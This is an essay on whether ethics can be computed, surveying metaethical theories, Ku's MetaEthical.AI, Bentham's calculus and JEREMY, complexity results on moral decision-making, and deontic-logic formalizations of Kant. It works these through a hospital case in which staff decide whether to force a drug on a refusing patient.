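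Inferring the action from the outcome gives the same verdict as the function. Suppose the staff are equally likely to accept the patient's refusal, persuade her or force the drug on her, and we learn only that she survived. Her chances of survival were 0.80, 0.90 and 0.98 respectively. Dividing each by their sum, 2.68, gives a probability of about 30% for acceptance, 34% for persuasion and 37% for force. Force is the most probable, so the staff ought to use it if the goal is that she survives.

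Finlay has to explain why moral statements rarely mention an end. People say "Grover ought to brush his teeth more often" even when they know Grover doesn't care about his health. Finlay thinks the speaker is talking as though everyone present shared the end, which is a way of demanding that they share it. He compares this to "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!", which people mostly say right after somebody has belched. A program that prints "forbidden" without displaying its goal could put the same kind of pressure on a nurse.

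Finlay admits that he has shown only that "ought" could work like this, and that most speakers don't believe they are leaving anything out. His theory also has an awkward consequence for ultimate ends. "Innocent people ought not to suffer" becomes "In order that innocent people not suffer, innocent people ought not to suffer", which is trivially true. In the same way, any goal state will pass a test that uses it as the standard. If the staff use survival as the standard for judging whether survival is the right goal, they will conclude that it is.

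He also rejects attempts to find the standard in human nature, such as Foot's in her later work. We can judge how a clock or a guide dog ought to behave from its function, but he doubts that facts about human nature matter to every person in the way moral facts are supposed to. A doctor could accept that respecting other people's choices is part of a flourishing human life and still ask why he should flourish.

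### An "ought" above all the others

There may be an "ought" that overrides the others and determines which standard people should use. Philosophers call it the "ought simpliciter", meaning what someone ought to do, full stop. Derek Baker argues in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter* that nobody has managed to say what it is.

Baker uses the story of Gyges, who can become king by murdering the present one. Gyges ought to kill him as a matter of self-interest, but morally he ought not to. A third "ought" would resolve this conflict only if it had some special authority over the other two. Philosophers say that it "overrides" or "trumps" them, but these are metaphors. If they mean that Gyges ought to obey it, we have to ask which "ought" that is, since by moral standards he ought to follow morality and by self-interested standards he ought to follow self-interest. If they mean that it will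 in fact move him to act, a strong desire could do that too.

Defining the special "ought" as the one that takes everything into account doesn't help, since two standards can cover the same facts and give them different weights. Another suggestion is to count every reason that any standard supplies, but Baker objects that a mafioso would then have a genuine reason to torture an informer simply because the Mafia's code calls for it.

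Judith Jarvis Thomson gives the most natural reply to Baker. Alfred is ill, and only a disgusting medicine can cure him. He asks whether he ought to take it. If we tell him that he ought to for the sake of his health, and ought not to for the sake of his enjoyment, he will probably ask again: "But ought I to take it?" It is hard to believe that his question makes no sense. Baker answers that Alfred wants a consideration that will move him, much as a person who can't decide where to eat may ask a friend to suggest a restaurant. That explains why Alfred asks, but it doesn't fully explain why he might later decide that he got the wrong answer. If a friend talks him out of taking the medicine, the friend has moved him, but Alfred may still later think the advice was terrible.

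In *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter*, Brown (2023) defends the special "ought" by separating judgements that commit a person to act from judgements that don't. A doctor can agree that the goal of survival requires force without being committed to using it. She would be committed only if she judged that she ought simpliciter to use it. This fits the three-argument function rather well, since its output is a judgement that a doctor can accept and then ignore. But even if Brown is right that there is a further question about what she ought simpliciter to do, that doesn't tell anyone how to compute the answer.

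### Who does the ethical work

The obvious objection to the function is that choosing the goal is the ethical work, and the function only does the arithmetic afterwards. An essay on computable ethics from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes this point with several moral theories. It treats utilitarianism as a search for the highest total happiness, Kant's ethics as a check that life would remain tolerable if everyone acted on the same rule, and Aristotle's as a feedback loop that keeps anger between too much and too little. Each version needs an input from outside the function, such as a measure of happiness, a level of misery that counts as intolerable, or an initial sense of what virtue is. The essay warns that human prejudices can enter through these inputs.

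The objection looks decisive in the patient's case. Each of the three options is the right one under some goal, so choosing the goal determines the verdict.

The arithmetic can still change people's minds, because it depends on facts they may have got wrong. Suppose the hospital checks its records and finds that patients who receive the drug by force often pull out their drips, so only 85% survive. Persuasion now scores highest on the goal "she survives", at 0.90. A doctor who cares only about survival and a colleague who also cares about the patient's choice had seemed to disagree about ethics, but with the correct figures they agree on what to do. The function can also show that some options are bad whichever goal is used. If the staff walk out without telling the patient which symptoms to watch for, she may have a 70% chance of surviving. The decision is still hers, but this option is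 worse than acceptance on two of the three goals and no better on the third.

None of this helps two people who accept all the figures and still want different things. They could use a second function to choose between their goals, but that function would need a goal too. Petersen describes the same difficulty for a machine that is supposed to learn its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake. Any reason to change that goal must come from some deeper standard, which was the machine's real final goal all along. Without a reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. He calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't change a person's goals unless the person already has some other goal.

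### Aims that come with being an agent

One way out of Hume's dilemma is to find an aim that nobody can lack, because having it is part of acting or deliberating at all. As Finlay reports, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard suggests that people who deliberate are trying to be true to the self-conception under which they value themselves, and David Velleman suggests that they are trying to act in ways that make sense to them. If an aim like this led to morality, a programmer could build it in without favouring anyone's opinions.

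Petersen places Korsgaard in a tradition going back to Kant, which holds that anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting in the world will thereby be ethical. He also reports Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wants to maximise the suffering in the world could be perfectly coherent.

Coherence does exclude some strange goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. In Sharon Street's version, a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will cancel, so she hires thugs to drag her to the appointment. Petersen thinks a person in such conflict with herself hardly counts as one agent.

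Petersen uses this to answer Hume's dilemma. Most final goals start out vague, and people fill in the details by making their goals cohere with one another and with their beliefs about the world. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide this reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. He also argues that an intelligent machine could easily copy or divide itself, and so would see no sharp line between its own goals and those of others, including its designers. Making all these goals cohere would be close to ethical reasoning. Still, he puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at only about 30%.

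Coherence does little to determine which goal a hospital should pursue when treating the patient. Without contradicting itself, it could pursue her survival, her control over the decision, both, or even empty beds. Requiring the hospital to take everyone's goals into account would rule out pursuing empty beds, but it would still allow the goal of Gibbard's Caligula, who takes everyone's goals into account in order to frustrate them.

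### Computing the goal from human brains

June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, has tried to compute the goal from what people would value if they reasoned better. Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, is a program with commentary. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, the post in which Ku introduced it, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The program then works roughly as follows:

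1. For each brain, it finds a decision algorithm whose steps match the brain's causal processes. It prefers algorithms that describe the brain's behaviour compactly and make the person come out as reasonable as possible.
2. It works out what the person's thoughts refer to, starting from sense data and building up more complex ideas through logic and causation.
3. It works out the person's "rational utility function", which is the value function that this decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions by its own standards, without unrelated distortions of value.
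4. It combines the results for all the brains with a social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's value functions into one.

The output is a value function that the three-argument function could use in place of a goal state. Ku wrote the program in setlX, a little-known language close to the notation of set theory. The program is hard to test because it needs an infinitely powerful computer, and Ku reported that about 42% of its procedures had an automated test.

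One reader expected the code to contain steps that nobody knows how to compute, but Ku knew of only one. The program uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which no algorithm can calculate for every case. Ku would replace it with an approximation. The rest should be computable, though Ku said it might take a "super-duper exponentially exponential" amount of computation. So the project doesn't give hospitals a program they could run, but it precisely defines a goal without having to list any moral principles, which most philosophical theories don't do.

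The definition also deals with the problem of argument order that arose for Yudkowsky's proposal. Ku's program looks at many ways a person's thinking could continue and combines the values they lead to, giving more weight to those that better satisfy the person's own standards for deciding what to value. So each person gets a single value function even if different continuations lead to different values.

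But someone had to choose that way of combining them. When a reader of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* asked how to tell a distortion from a value, Ku answered that the program follows changes that come from a person's higher-order decisions, which are decisions about what to value or how to decide. This works only if people have standards for such decisions and those standards settle enough. A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart* doubted this and suggested that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games around them. Ku agreed that people's actual views don't closely follow correct reasoning from their fundamental norms, and said such reasoning is only one influence among others.

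A more obvious choice is to include only adult human brains, which means children and animals count only as far as adults would care about them on reflection. The social welfare function matters too. If one policy gives two people 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 each, a function that adds up the values ranks the first policy higher, while one that protects the worse-off person ranks the second higher. The whole approach also assumes that people should get what they would value on reflection. That standard is attractive, but it could endorse cruelty if the sample included enough people like the coherent Caligula.

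### Choosing the goal openly

If somebody has to choose a goal, they can at least acknowledge that they chose it. *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI* describes a preliminary system for scoring the ethics of decisions. Its builder tests the results against his own values and intuitions, which he doesn't present as the right ones.

Carlsmith suspects that ethics is a very general form of deciding what to do, and that it was never a matter of mapping an independent moral reality. On that view, choosing a goal isn't a failure to discover one. Foot's volunteers are in a similar position, as are the people Baker calls partisans of morality, who side with morality without believing that some further truth obliges everyone to do the same.

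An anti-realist who would rather judge case by case can still run into contradictions. Carlsmith considers three claims that many people find plausible: that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. A realist will conclude that at least one claim is false, since they can't all be true, but it is less obvious why someone who thinks she is only making choices should mind the contradiction. Some say they just happen to like consistency. Carlsmith finds this an inadequate defence of systematic ethics, because it makes avoiding contradiction one taste among many, like collecting stamps.

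A program makes the problem harder to ignore because it must give identical inputs identical verdicts. The programmer has to either include distance in the description of each case or change one of the two verdicts. Whichever she chooses will also apply to every other case that the function covers.

Being open about a function's goal doesn't make the goal a good one. If a hospital announced that its function aims to empty beds, the verdicts would be just as bad as if it had kept quiet, but the patient, who has the most at stake, would know what to object to. The hospital could print the goal beside every verdict: "Force the drug on her, if her survival is all that matters." Most nurses would want to argue about whether her survival is all that matters before forcing the drug on her.

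## Computing the best outcome, and what it costs

Suppose the hospital staff agree to do whatever leaves everyone affected with the most pleasure and the least pain. They now have a value function, and all that remains seems to be adding up the pleasure and pain from each action. Programmers have written code that does this. It is short and runs quickly when someone else predicts each action's results and there are only a few actions to compare.

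### From Bentham's calculus to JEREMY

In chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham explains how a legislator should measure pleasures and pains. For a single person, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (how soon it will come). Someone judging the act that causes it must also consider its fecundity, the chance that more of the same will follow, and its purity, the chance that the opposite won't follow. The seventh factor is extent, the number of people affected.

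If the staff force antibiotics on the patient, her relief from the infection is near and fairly certain. It is also fecund if she goes back to a life she enjoys, but impure if she then spends years afraid of hospitals. Bentham adds up one person's pleasures, subtracts the pains, does the same for everyone else, and adds the results.

Anderson and colleagues turned a simplified version of this into a program called JEREMY. The user enters an action, the name of a person it affects, and a rough estimate of how pleasant or unpleasant the effect will be and how likely it is. JEREMY converts "very pleasurable" to 2, "somewhat pleasurable" to 1, neutral to 0, and the two grades of displeasure to −1 and −2. "Very likely" becomes 0.8, "somewhat likely" 0.5 and "not very likely" 0.2. The program then calculates

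net pleasure of an action = sum, over everyone affected, of amount × likelihood

and recommends the action with the highest total, or several if they tie. With some invented estimates for the patient and her husband, the calculation looks like this:

| | Patient | Husband | Net pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept her refusal | 1 × 0.8 | −2 × 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Try to persuade her | −1 × 0.5 | 1 × 0.8 | 0.3 |
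| Force the drug on her | −2 × 0.8 | 2 × 0.5 | −0.6 |

JEREMY recommends persuasion. But if five more relatives feel exactly as the husband does, force scores 4.4 and persuasion 4.3, so JEREMY recommends holding her down. Enough relatives who share his feelings can always outweigh hers. Anderson and colleagues report that most ethicists reject the theory because it can permit violating one person's rights, or even killing her, for a larger total. They moved on to a theory with several duties.

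The totals also depend on the numbers assigned to the words. If "very" counted as 3 instead of 2, three relatives would be enough for force to win, and the meaning of "very pleasurable" doesn't settle whether it is worth two or three times as much as "somewhat pleasurable". Comparing different people's feelings is even harder. JEREMY counts a unit of the patient's distress as equal to a unit of her brother-in-law's relief, but nobody has an instrument that could check whether they are equal. If a unit of hers were twice as large, persuasion would beat force by 3.8 to 2.8 even with all six relatives.

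JEREMY also takes the outcomes as given. Anderson and colleagues argue that a machine with the same data a person would need could follow the theory at least as well as a person, and perhaps better, because it does the arithmetic strictly, is impartial and can consider every possible action. The condition about data is reasonable, but meeting it requires predicting how each action will affect each person, which is most of the work of applying the theory. The number of possible actions may also be very large.

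### When actions combine

Stenseke imagines an oracle that immediately gives the moral value of any action's outcome, so that he can study the length of the list separately from the difficulty of prediction. A program can then easily choose the best of *n* actions by querying the oracle about each one and keeping the best so far, so twice as many actions take about twice as long. If each outcome has several values that add up, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, the program needs one query per action per value, which is still quick.

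But the staff can do more than one thing. Suppose they can call the patient's husband, bring in a second doctor, lower her fever, and explain the risks again. The husband and the second doctor might each help, but together they might make her feel cornered. So the program has to evaluate combinations of actions, and the number of combinations grows as it did with the salads. Four actions have 15 combinations, and thirty have over a billion.

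Order can matter too, because an explanation will do more good once her fever has come down. If the staff can take one or more of the four actions in any order, they have 64 possible plans. With ten actions, they have 9,864,100.

If the oracle's answers can be anything at all, a program has to query it about every combination, because any combination it skips could be the best. The proof uses no unproved conjecture about computers, but it does assume that the values follow no pattern the program could use. If the value of a combination were just the sum of the values of its parts, the program could query each action once and keep the ones that do some good. If five actions out of thirty affect one another and the rest simply add up, the program needs one query for each of the 31 combinations of those five and one for each of the other 25 actions, which makes 56 queries instead of a billion.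 Limiting the length of the plan also helps, since there are only 465 ways to choose one or two actions out of thirty.

Stenseke defends his simplified problems by arguing that real ones contain at least as much information. That is probably true, but extra information can make a problem easier. For example, someone who learns which five actions interact has far less work to do.

### Predicting what an action will do

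No oracle is available to supply the outcomes, so the program must predict them from a model of cause and effect. The usual model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each fact has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. Stenseke draws one for a runaway trolley. It has eight yes-or-no facts, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the operators are stressed, whether someone pulls the lever, and whether the trolley is heading for five people or for one.

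Calculating the exact probability of one fact from such a network is called exact inference. The obvious method is to list every combination of facts and add up the probabilities of the relevant ones. Eight yes-or-no facts have 256 combinations, but thirty have over a billion. If the facts form a chain, in which each depends only on the one before it, the program can work along the chain one step at a time, which takes little computation. There may be no such shortcut for networks with many crossing arrows, and exact inference is NP-hard in general.

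NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which someone can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, the rate of growth that counts as tractable. A typical example is "Is there a rota that satisfies all the nurses' requests?" Finding such a rota may take a long time, but checking one is easy. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. This conjecture is written P ≠ NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. Stenseke assumes it but notes that nobody has proved it.

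A rota also shows why inference is so hard. Imagine a network in which coin tosses determine every shift and a final variable is true if all requests are satisfied. The probability that this variable is true is above zero exactly when some rota satisfies every request. A program that could quickly calculate probabilities in any network could therefore be used to check quickly whether any set of requests can be met.

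Approximation doesn't always avoid the problem. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the true probability must still distinguish zero from a tiny positive number, and that distinction is enough to answer the question about the rota. Stenseke cites a 1993 proof that approximate inference is also NP-hard in general.

Some approximations, however, take little computation. If a hospital has a complete network and wants to know how often an action leads to recovery, it can simulate the action 10,000 times and count the recoveries. The estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the true figure, however many facts the network contains. Estimation becomes difficult again when the staff also want to account for what they have already observed, because they then have to discard every simulated patient who doesn't match the real one. If each of twenty independent observations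 fits half the simulated patients, only about one in a million will match them all.

The world also changes while people are deciding. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where an unwatched child may get into trouble and nobody learns what it is doing. A ward with thirty patients and four nurses has the same structure. Finding the best way to allocate attention in such cases is PSPACE-hard, which puts it at least as high as NP-hard problems on the scale of difficulty and probably higher. Even telling whether the best possible policy achieves anything at all is that hard, so no efficient method can guarantee a result within a fixed proportion of the best. (If the planning has no end date and the planner can observe only part of the situation, finding the best policy is undecidable.)

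### Rules, learning and the Moral Tractability Thesis

Checking an action against rules can take much less computation than finding the best outcome. In a study by Lindner and colleagues, which Stenseke cites, checking whether a plan contains any forbidden act took time proportional to the length of the plan. The utilitarian check was PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A machine that stored the right response to every situation could act almost instantly.

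Stenseke answers that somebody has to recognise the situation and work out the right response in advance. A rule such as "accept a refusal from any adult who understands her condition" is quick to apply because doctors and lawyers have already done much of the thinking. If the rule is a poor one, applying it quickly doesn't help, and people will only discover the problem by comparing it with alternatives. Some rules also take a lot of computation to follow. If a rule requires people to act on whatever stable arrangement would benefit them most in total, given that each responds to the others, working out what to do can be NP-hard.

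A program that learns from examples has to assume that the world follows some patterns rather than others. Suppose it tries to predict whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. Whatever method it uses, it will get every day right in one sequence and every day wrong in another, and on average it will be wrong half the time. Such results, known as "no free lunch" theorems, show that no method of learning is good at everything. For a moral learner, the choice of which patterns to assume may itself need a moral defence.

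With such an assumption, the number of examples can be modest. Stenseke gives a standard formula for a learner that chooses from a finite list of possible rules:

number of examples = (1/ε) × ln(number of rules / δ)

Here ε is the tolerated error rate on new cases, δ is the accepted risk of exceeding that rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. With both ε and δ set at 5%, a list of a thousand rules requires about 200 examples, and a list of a million requires only about 340. The formula assumes that the right rule is on the list and that new cases resemble the old ones. Searching the list for a rule that fits the examples can still be NP-hard.

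Stenseke concludes from this that moral behaviour, problem-solving and thinking are all limited by what is computationally tractable. He calls this the Moral Tractability Thesis. Part of it is that a psychological theory is probably wrong if it has people making moral decisions by solving a problem that no brain could solve in time. He admits that applying his results to human beings rests on speculative assumptions, since nobody knows whether the brain is a computer or, if it is, what sort.

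The other part is about moral theories. Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Stenseke extends this to calculation. A theory meant to guide people shouldn't give them problems they can't solve, and if someone acts badly, it matters whether they could have found the right answer. A nurse has hardly done wrong by missing the best of ten million plans, but she may have done wrong if she never asked why the patient was refusing.

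Tractability here depends on more than whether a method runs in polynomial time. As Stenseke points out, a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to use, while one that grows exponentially may be practical if only a small part of the problem causes the growth. The five interacting actions were an example of the second case.

### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

Stenseke's boldest claim is that perfect moral machines are impossible. In the 2023 preprint, Stenseke says this can be "firmly" concluded and attaches no condition. Stenseke repeats the claim unchanged in the introduction to the 2024 published version, but adds in that version's discussion of moral machines that the conclusion holds given that P ≠ NP and the Extended Church–Turing Thesis is false.

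The second condition looks like a slip, because Stenseke's argument needs the Extended Church–Turing Thesis to be true. The thesis holds that no physical machine can solve in polynomial time a problem that takes an ordinary computer exponential time. If it were false, some new kind of machine might solve such problems quickly, which would weaken the argument.

Even with that corrected, P ≠ NP would mean only that no method solves an NP-hard problem correctly and in polynomial time for every input, however large. It wouldn't rule out a machine that is always right but sometimes very slow, or one that is fast and right about every patient a hospital will ever admit. The undecidable problems on Stenseke's list are a stronger obstacle and don't depend on P ≠ NP, but they arise only under special conditions, such as planning over an infinite time horizon.

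"Perfect" also means optimal here. Many people think morality doesn't demand the best action, only one that isn't wrong. Stenseke replies that someone would still have to justify where to draw the line between wrong and permissible actions. This is a fair demand, but the justification would be an ethical argument, and the complexity results don't show that nobody can supply one.

### The price of looking wider and further

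A machine that can't consider everything has to choose what to leave out. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) models that choice mathematically. It represents the world as a graph, with a point for each person or other morally relevant entity and a line wherever one directly influences another. Each entity has a state that changes from one time step to the next, depending on its previous state, its neighbours' states and the action someone takes.

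A welfare function U gives a number to the state of the whole graph at each moment. It adds a term for each individual and a term for each connected pair. The ideal value of a course of action is then

M* = U(0) + γU(1) + γ²U(2) + …

where U(t) is welfare at step *t* and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Bentham's propinquity has returned as a multiplier.

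An agent with unlimited resources would choose whatever makes M* highest, but a real agent saves computation by grouping individuals together and looking only a certain number of steps ahead. Kanwal and colleagues define breadth as the number of points and lines the agent keeps in its simplified graph, and depth as the number of steps it looks ahead. Moral regret is the ideal value of the best course of action minus that of the course the agent chooses.

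In their simplest model of the computation required, simulating more individuals at each step leaves less computation for looking ahead. If the work grows in proportion to both breadth and depth, and storing the graph takes little computation, doubling the breadth halves the depth. So two nurses could share all their values and still disagree about a patient, because one is thinking about everyone on the ward this week and the other about this patient over the next ten years.

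Kanwal and colleagues work through an example about moderating a social network. It has two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two pairs. The moderator can sanction users, which makes them less polarised at once but also creates resentment that spreads slowly through their contacts. These are the values of three policies, where higher, or less negative, is better:

| Steps ahead | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
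|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, because that quickly stops polarisation from spreading. A moderator who looks ten steps ahead sees the backlash and leaves the connector alone, which is the better policy. The short-sighted choice has a regret of about 0.32. A moderator who groups the connector with the extremists does equally badly however far ahead they look, because they have to treat all three users alike.

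The example uses a discount factor of 0.9, so the present and the next two steps carry only 27% of the total weight. Covering 99.5% of the weight takes about 50 steps, or about 530 with a discount factor of 0.99. Choosing the discount factor means deciding how much future suffering should count, which is an ethical question, and that choice largely determines how much computing the function needs.

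Kanwal and colleagues assume that the welfare function and the laws by which the graph changes are fixed and known, and they say that they aren't arguing for any particular values. They define moral progress as a reduction in regret, as measured by that function. If the function valued empty beds, a hospital that got better at emptying them would be making moral progress in this sense.

This limits what they can say about ethical theories. They suggest treating the main theories as ways of allocating limited computing power. A utilitarian considers many people in moderate depth, a contractualist considers a few people in great depth, and a virtue ethicist relies on trained dispositions and doesn't look ahead at all. They call these sketches caricatures. The idea explains why a utilitarian might sometimes act like a Kantian to save time, but a Kantian nurse who refuses to inject the patient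 isn't trying to approximate a welfare total. She would refuse even with unlimited computing power, and her refusal would count as regret in the model whenever force produced more welfare.

Regret is also hard to use outside toy examples. Calculating it requires the ideal value of the best course of action, which an agent with limited resources can't work out. Kanwal and colleagues could find this value by simulating 2,000 steps because their example had only five users and three policies. A hospital could not do that for everyone its decisions affect.

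### What hardness leaves open

NP-hard problems are still computable, so none of this shows that ethics can't be computed. A program that checks every combination of thirty actions will finish and return the best one. At a million combinations per second, it would take about 18 minutes, which is too long in an emergency but acceptable for a hospital writing next year's policy.

Hardness results are also mostly about worst cases. They show that every method will be too slow on some inputs as the inputs grow, but those inputs may look nothing like the decisions made on a ward. Stenseke accepts that small inputs, such as the nurse's three options, cause no serious trouble, and that a method too slow in general may work well on problems with structure it can exploit. He adds, correctly, that real problems are not guaranteed to have that structure. Simplifying a network to make it run faster may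 also remove an arrow that affects the answer.

When finding the best answer would take too much computation, a good one may still be quick to find. Suppose a city wants to open five clinics and has thirty possible sites. There are 142,506 ways to choose five. A simpler method picks the best single site, then repeatedly adds the site that brings the most extra benefit, which takes only 140 checks. Mathematicians have proved that this method achieves at least 63% of the maximum benefit if a new clinic never makes things worse and adds less the more clinics there already are.

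Stenseke is wary of such guarantees in ethics. If the best outcome is worth 100 and the approximation achieves 50, he asks who is to say that this is close enough. The answer depends on what would have happened otherwise. Nobody has the plan worth 100, so if the officials would have chosen one worth 40, the city should take the one worth 50. Cases like the ward with too few nurses are harder, because no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of the maximum.

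People face the same limits. Nobody at the bedside checks ten million plans or calculates exact probabilities in a tangled network, and unless brains can do something that computers can't, nobody could. Stenseke cites an experiment by Greene and colleagues in which an extra mental task slowed people's utilitarian judgements but not their other moral judgements, which suggests that weighing consequences is demanding for people too. Intractability means that neither people nor machines can promise the best outcome every time. If it also meant that machines can't do ethics, it would mean that people can't either.

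The results also don't refute consequentialism as a criterion of rightness, which can be correct even if no one can calculate which actions meet it. But they do seem to weaken the suggestion that governments and companies should apply the utilitarian criterion directly to large, slow decisions. Those decisions allow more time for calculation, but they also involve the most people, the most possible actions and the longest chains of effects. The calculation therefore grows much faster than the time available, and a health ministry may need rules of thumb even more than a nurse does.

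Someone who defends a rule of thumb still has to show that it does well by the standard, which raises a similar difficulty. One question to the oracle would give the value of a single plan, but confirming that the plan is the best might require asking about all the others. Comparing two rules is much easier. A hospital could use one rule for refusals on half its wards and another on the rest, then check after a year which patients had fared better by its chosen value function. It would then know which rule was better, but not how far either fell short of the best.

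## Computing from duties and rules

The Kantian nurse refuses to inject the patient because she thinks forcing a drug on someone is the wrong kind of act, and she may also care why the doctor wants to do it. A program that reasons as she does has to represent duties and purposes as well as outcomes. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) survey attempts to build one in *Computational Machine Ethics*. People have programmed general rules including Kant's categorical imperative, the doctrine of double effect and W. D. Ross's prima facie duties. One open question they list is who should decide what "ethical" means for a machine, and in every system below, a person makes part of that decision.

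### Required, permitted and forbidden

Several of these systems use deontic logic, which adds an operator for obligation to ordinary logic. If A is a statement such as "the staff ask for consent", O(A) means that A is obligatory. The other two verdicts follow from it:

- A is forbidden if O(not A), so an act is forbidden when leaving it undone is obligatory.
- A is permitted if O(not A) is false.

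Logicians usually count O(A) as true if A holds in every possible world where people do everything they should. Since A can't be both true and false in such a world, an act and its omission are never both obligatory in the standard logic. A more flexible version, dyadic deontic logic, uses O{A|B} to mean "A is obligatory in circumstances B". The staff can then have a duty to ask for consent if the patient is awake, but not if she is unconscious and dying.

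This notation doesn't determine which acts are obligatory, so someone has to add moral axioms, and even the most obvious ones give wrong results in some cases. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, gives the example of "do not harm". A surgeon who cuts into a willing patient causes harm, so a program with this axiom forbids the operation. The programmer can add an exception for surgery, but will then need others for vaccinations, tattoos and boxing. The axiom also doesn't include the purpose of the cut, so the program can't distinguish the surgeon from a mugger with a knife.

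### If everyone did the same

Olson's alternative, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, replaces the list of axioms with one principle from Kant, that you should act only on maxims you could consistently will everyone to act on. A maxim here has the form "I will do this action for this purpose", where the purpose is the agent's own.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of inconsistency Kant had in mind. One reading forbids an act if it would become impossible once everyone did it. This rules out false promises, because no one could make them if promising had collapsed, but it doesn't rule out murder, which would remain possible however many people committed it. Olson follows Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill, who ask instead whether the action would still achieve its purpose if everyone did it.

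Suppose Karli wants money to travel, and is thinking of promising to repay her friend Jan without meaning to. The logic tests her maxim in three steps:

1. It writes the maxim as an action for a purpose: Karli makes a false promise to Jan so that Karli has travel money.
2. It replaces the names with variables to get a universal law: everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody.
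3. It supposes that Karli wills both the maxim and the law, and looks for a contradiction.

Willing the maxim commits Karli to thinking that her false promise will get her the money. But if everyone in her position makes false promises, nobody will believe them, and hers won't get her the money. She is therefore willing a world in which the promise both works and doesn't work, so the logic forbids it.

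The proof needs three background facts: someone else also wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the person who hears it believes it, and people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. The method is attractive because none of these is a moral claim. But the last one is much too strong, since people go on lending money even though many borrowers default. It also makes the universal law unnecessary, because Karli's own false promise is enough to make every promise unbelievable, so her maxim defeats itself before anyone copies her. And if the facts include a single liar, the logic forbids Karli to make even an honest promise, because Jan wouldn't believe that either. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add words such as "most" and "few" to the logic.

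Missing facts cause the opposite problem. The logic permits any maxim that doesn't lead to a contradiction, so a program with no facts about promises would permit Karli's.

In Olson's next case, Karli considers murdering the other candidate for a job so that she can get the job and keep it securely. Here the universal law does matter, because if everyone did this, a rival would murder Karli and she wouldn't keep the job for long. The verdict against the murder is right, but it depends heavily on her purpose. If she hates Jan and only wants Jan dead, killing her would achieve that however many people did the same. The logic would then permit the murder unless its facts included someone who wanted Karli dead.

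Karli's last maxim is never to help anyone, so that she has time for leisure. Olson adds the facts that everyone wants leisure and that nobody stays alive without help from someone. If nobody helped anyone, Karli would be dead and couldn't will anything. It follows that she must help somebody at some point. Kantians call this an imperfect duty, in contrast to the perfect duty never to make false promises. Because the definition of "obligatory" keeps the purpose fixed, the formal result is that Karli must help someone *in order to have leisure time*. This is odder than the English version, since the logic is designed to take account of people's reasons and this is a peculiar reason for helping.

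Olson argues that the surgeon passes the test, because cutting into willing patients would still save lives if every surgeon did it. The doctor who wants to force antibiotics on our patient may pass as well, because the drug would still cure infections if everyone who wanted a patient to survive used force. The logic would forbid force only if someone added the fact that frightened patients stay away from hospitals, so fewer people would be saved if everyone used it. The calculation doesn't include her right to refuse. Another of Kant's formulas, which forbids treating people merely as means, seems better suited to her case, but Olson chose the universal law because it is more formal.

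### Choosing the maxim

The logic also needs someone to supply the maxim, and one act can have many true descriptions. Olson points out that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" accurately describes Jan's murder, and that the logic might permit the murder under that description.

Singh (2022) ran into a related difficulty in *Automated Kantian Ethics* with an earlier system based on the same reading of Kant. Each maxim in the system consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. The system adds about 100 lines of code to an existing version of dyadic deontic logic in Isabelle, a program that finds and checks proofs. It proves, for example, that lying is forbidden and joking is permitted. A lie achieves its goal only if somebody believes it, and Singh supplies the fact that nobody believes a falsehood that everyone tells, whereas a joke can amuse people who don't believe it.

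If maxims can include circumstances, people can tailor them to suit themselves. A man called John Doe could adopt the maxim of lying for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. If only people called John Doe told such lies, people would go on trusting most speakers, and the lies would still work. Singh would like to exclude the name as morally irrelevant, but has no general method for telling which circumstances are relevant. Olson avoids this kind of tailoring by leaving circumstances out and turning names into variables. As a result, the logic can't take account of context, which Olson agrees matters.

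People can also choose the wrong maxim in good faith. Singh mentions critics who worry that Kant's test forbids a man to marry a man, because sexual reproduction would stop if all men did so. Kantians often reply that the man's real maxim is to marry the person he loves, which everyone could adopt. That is a good reply, but it depends on knowing why people marry, and whoever writes the maxim has to supply that knowledge to Singh's system.

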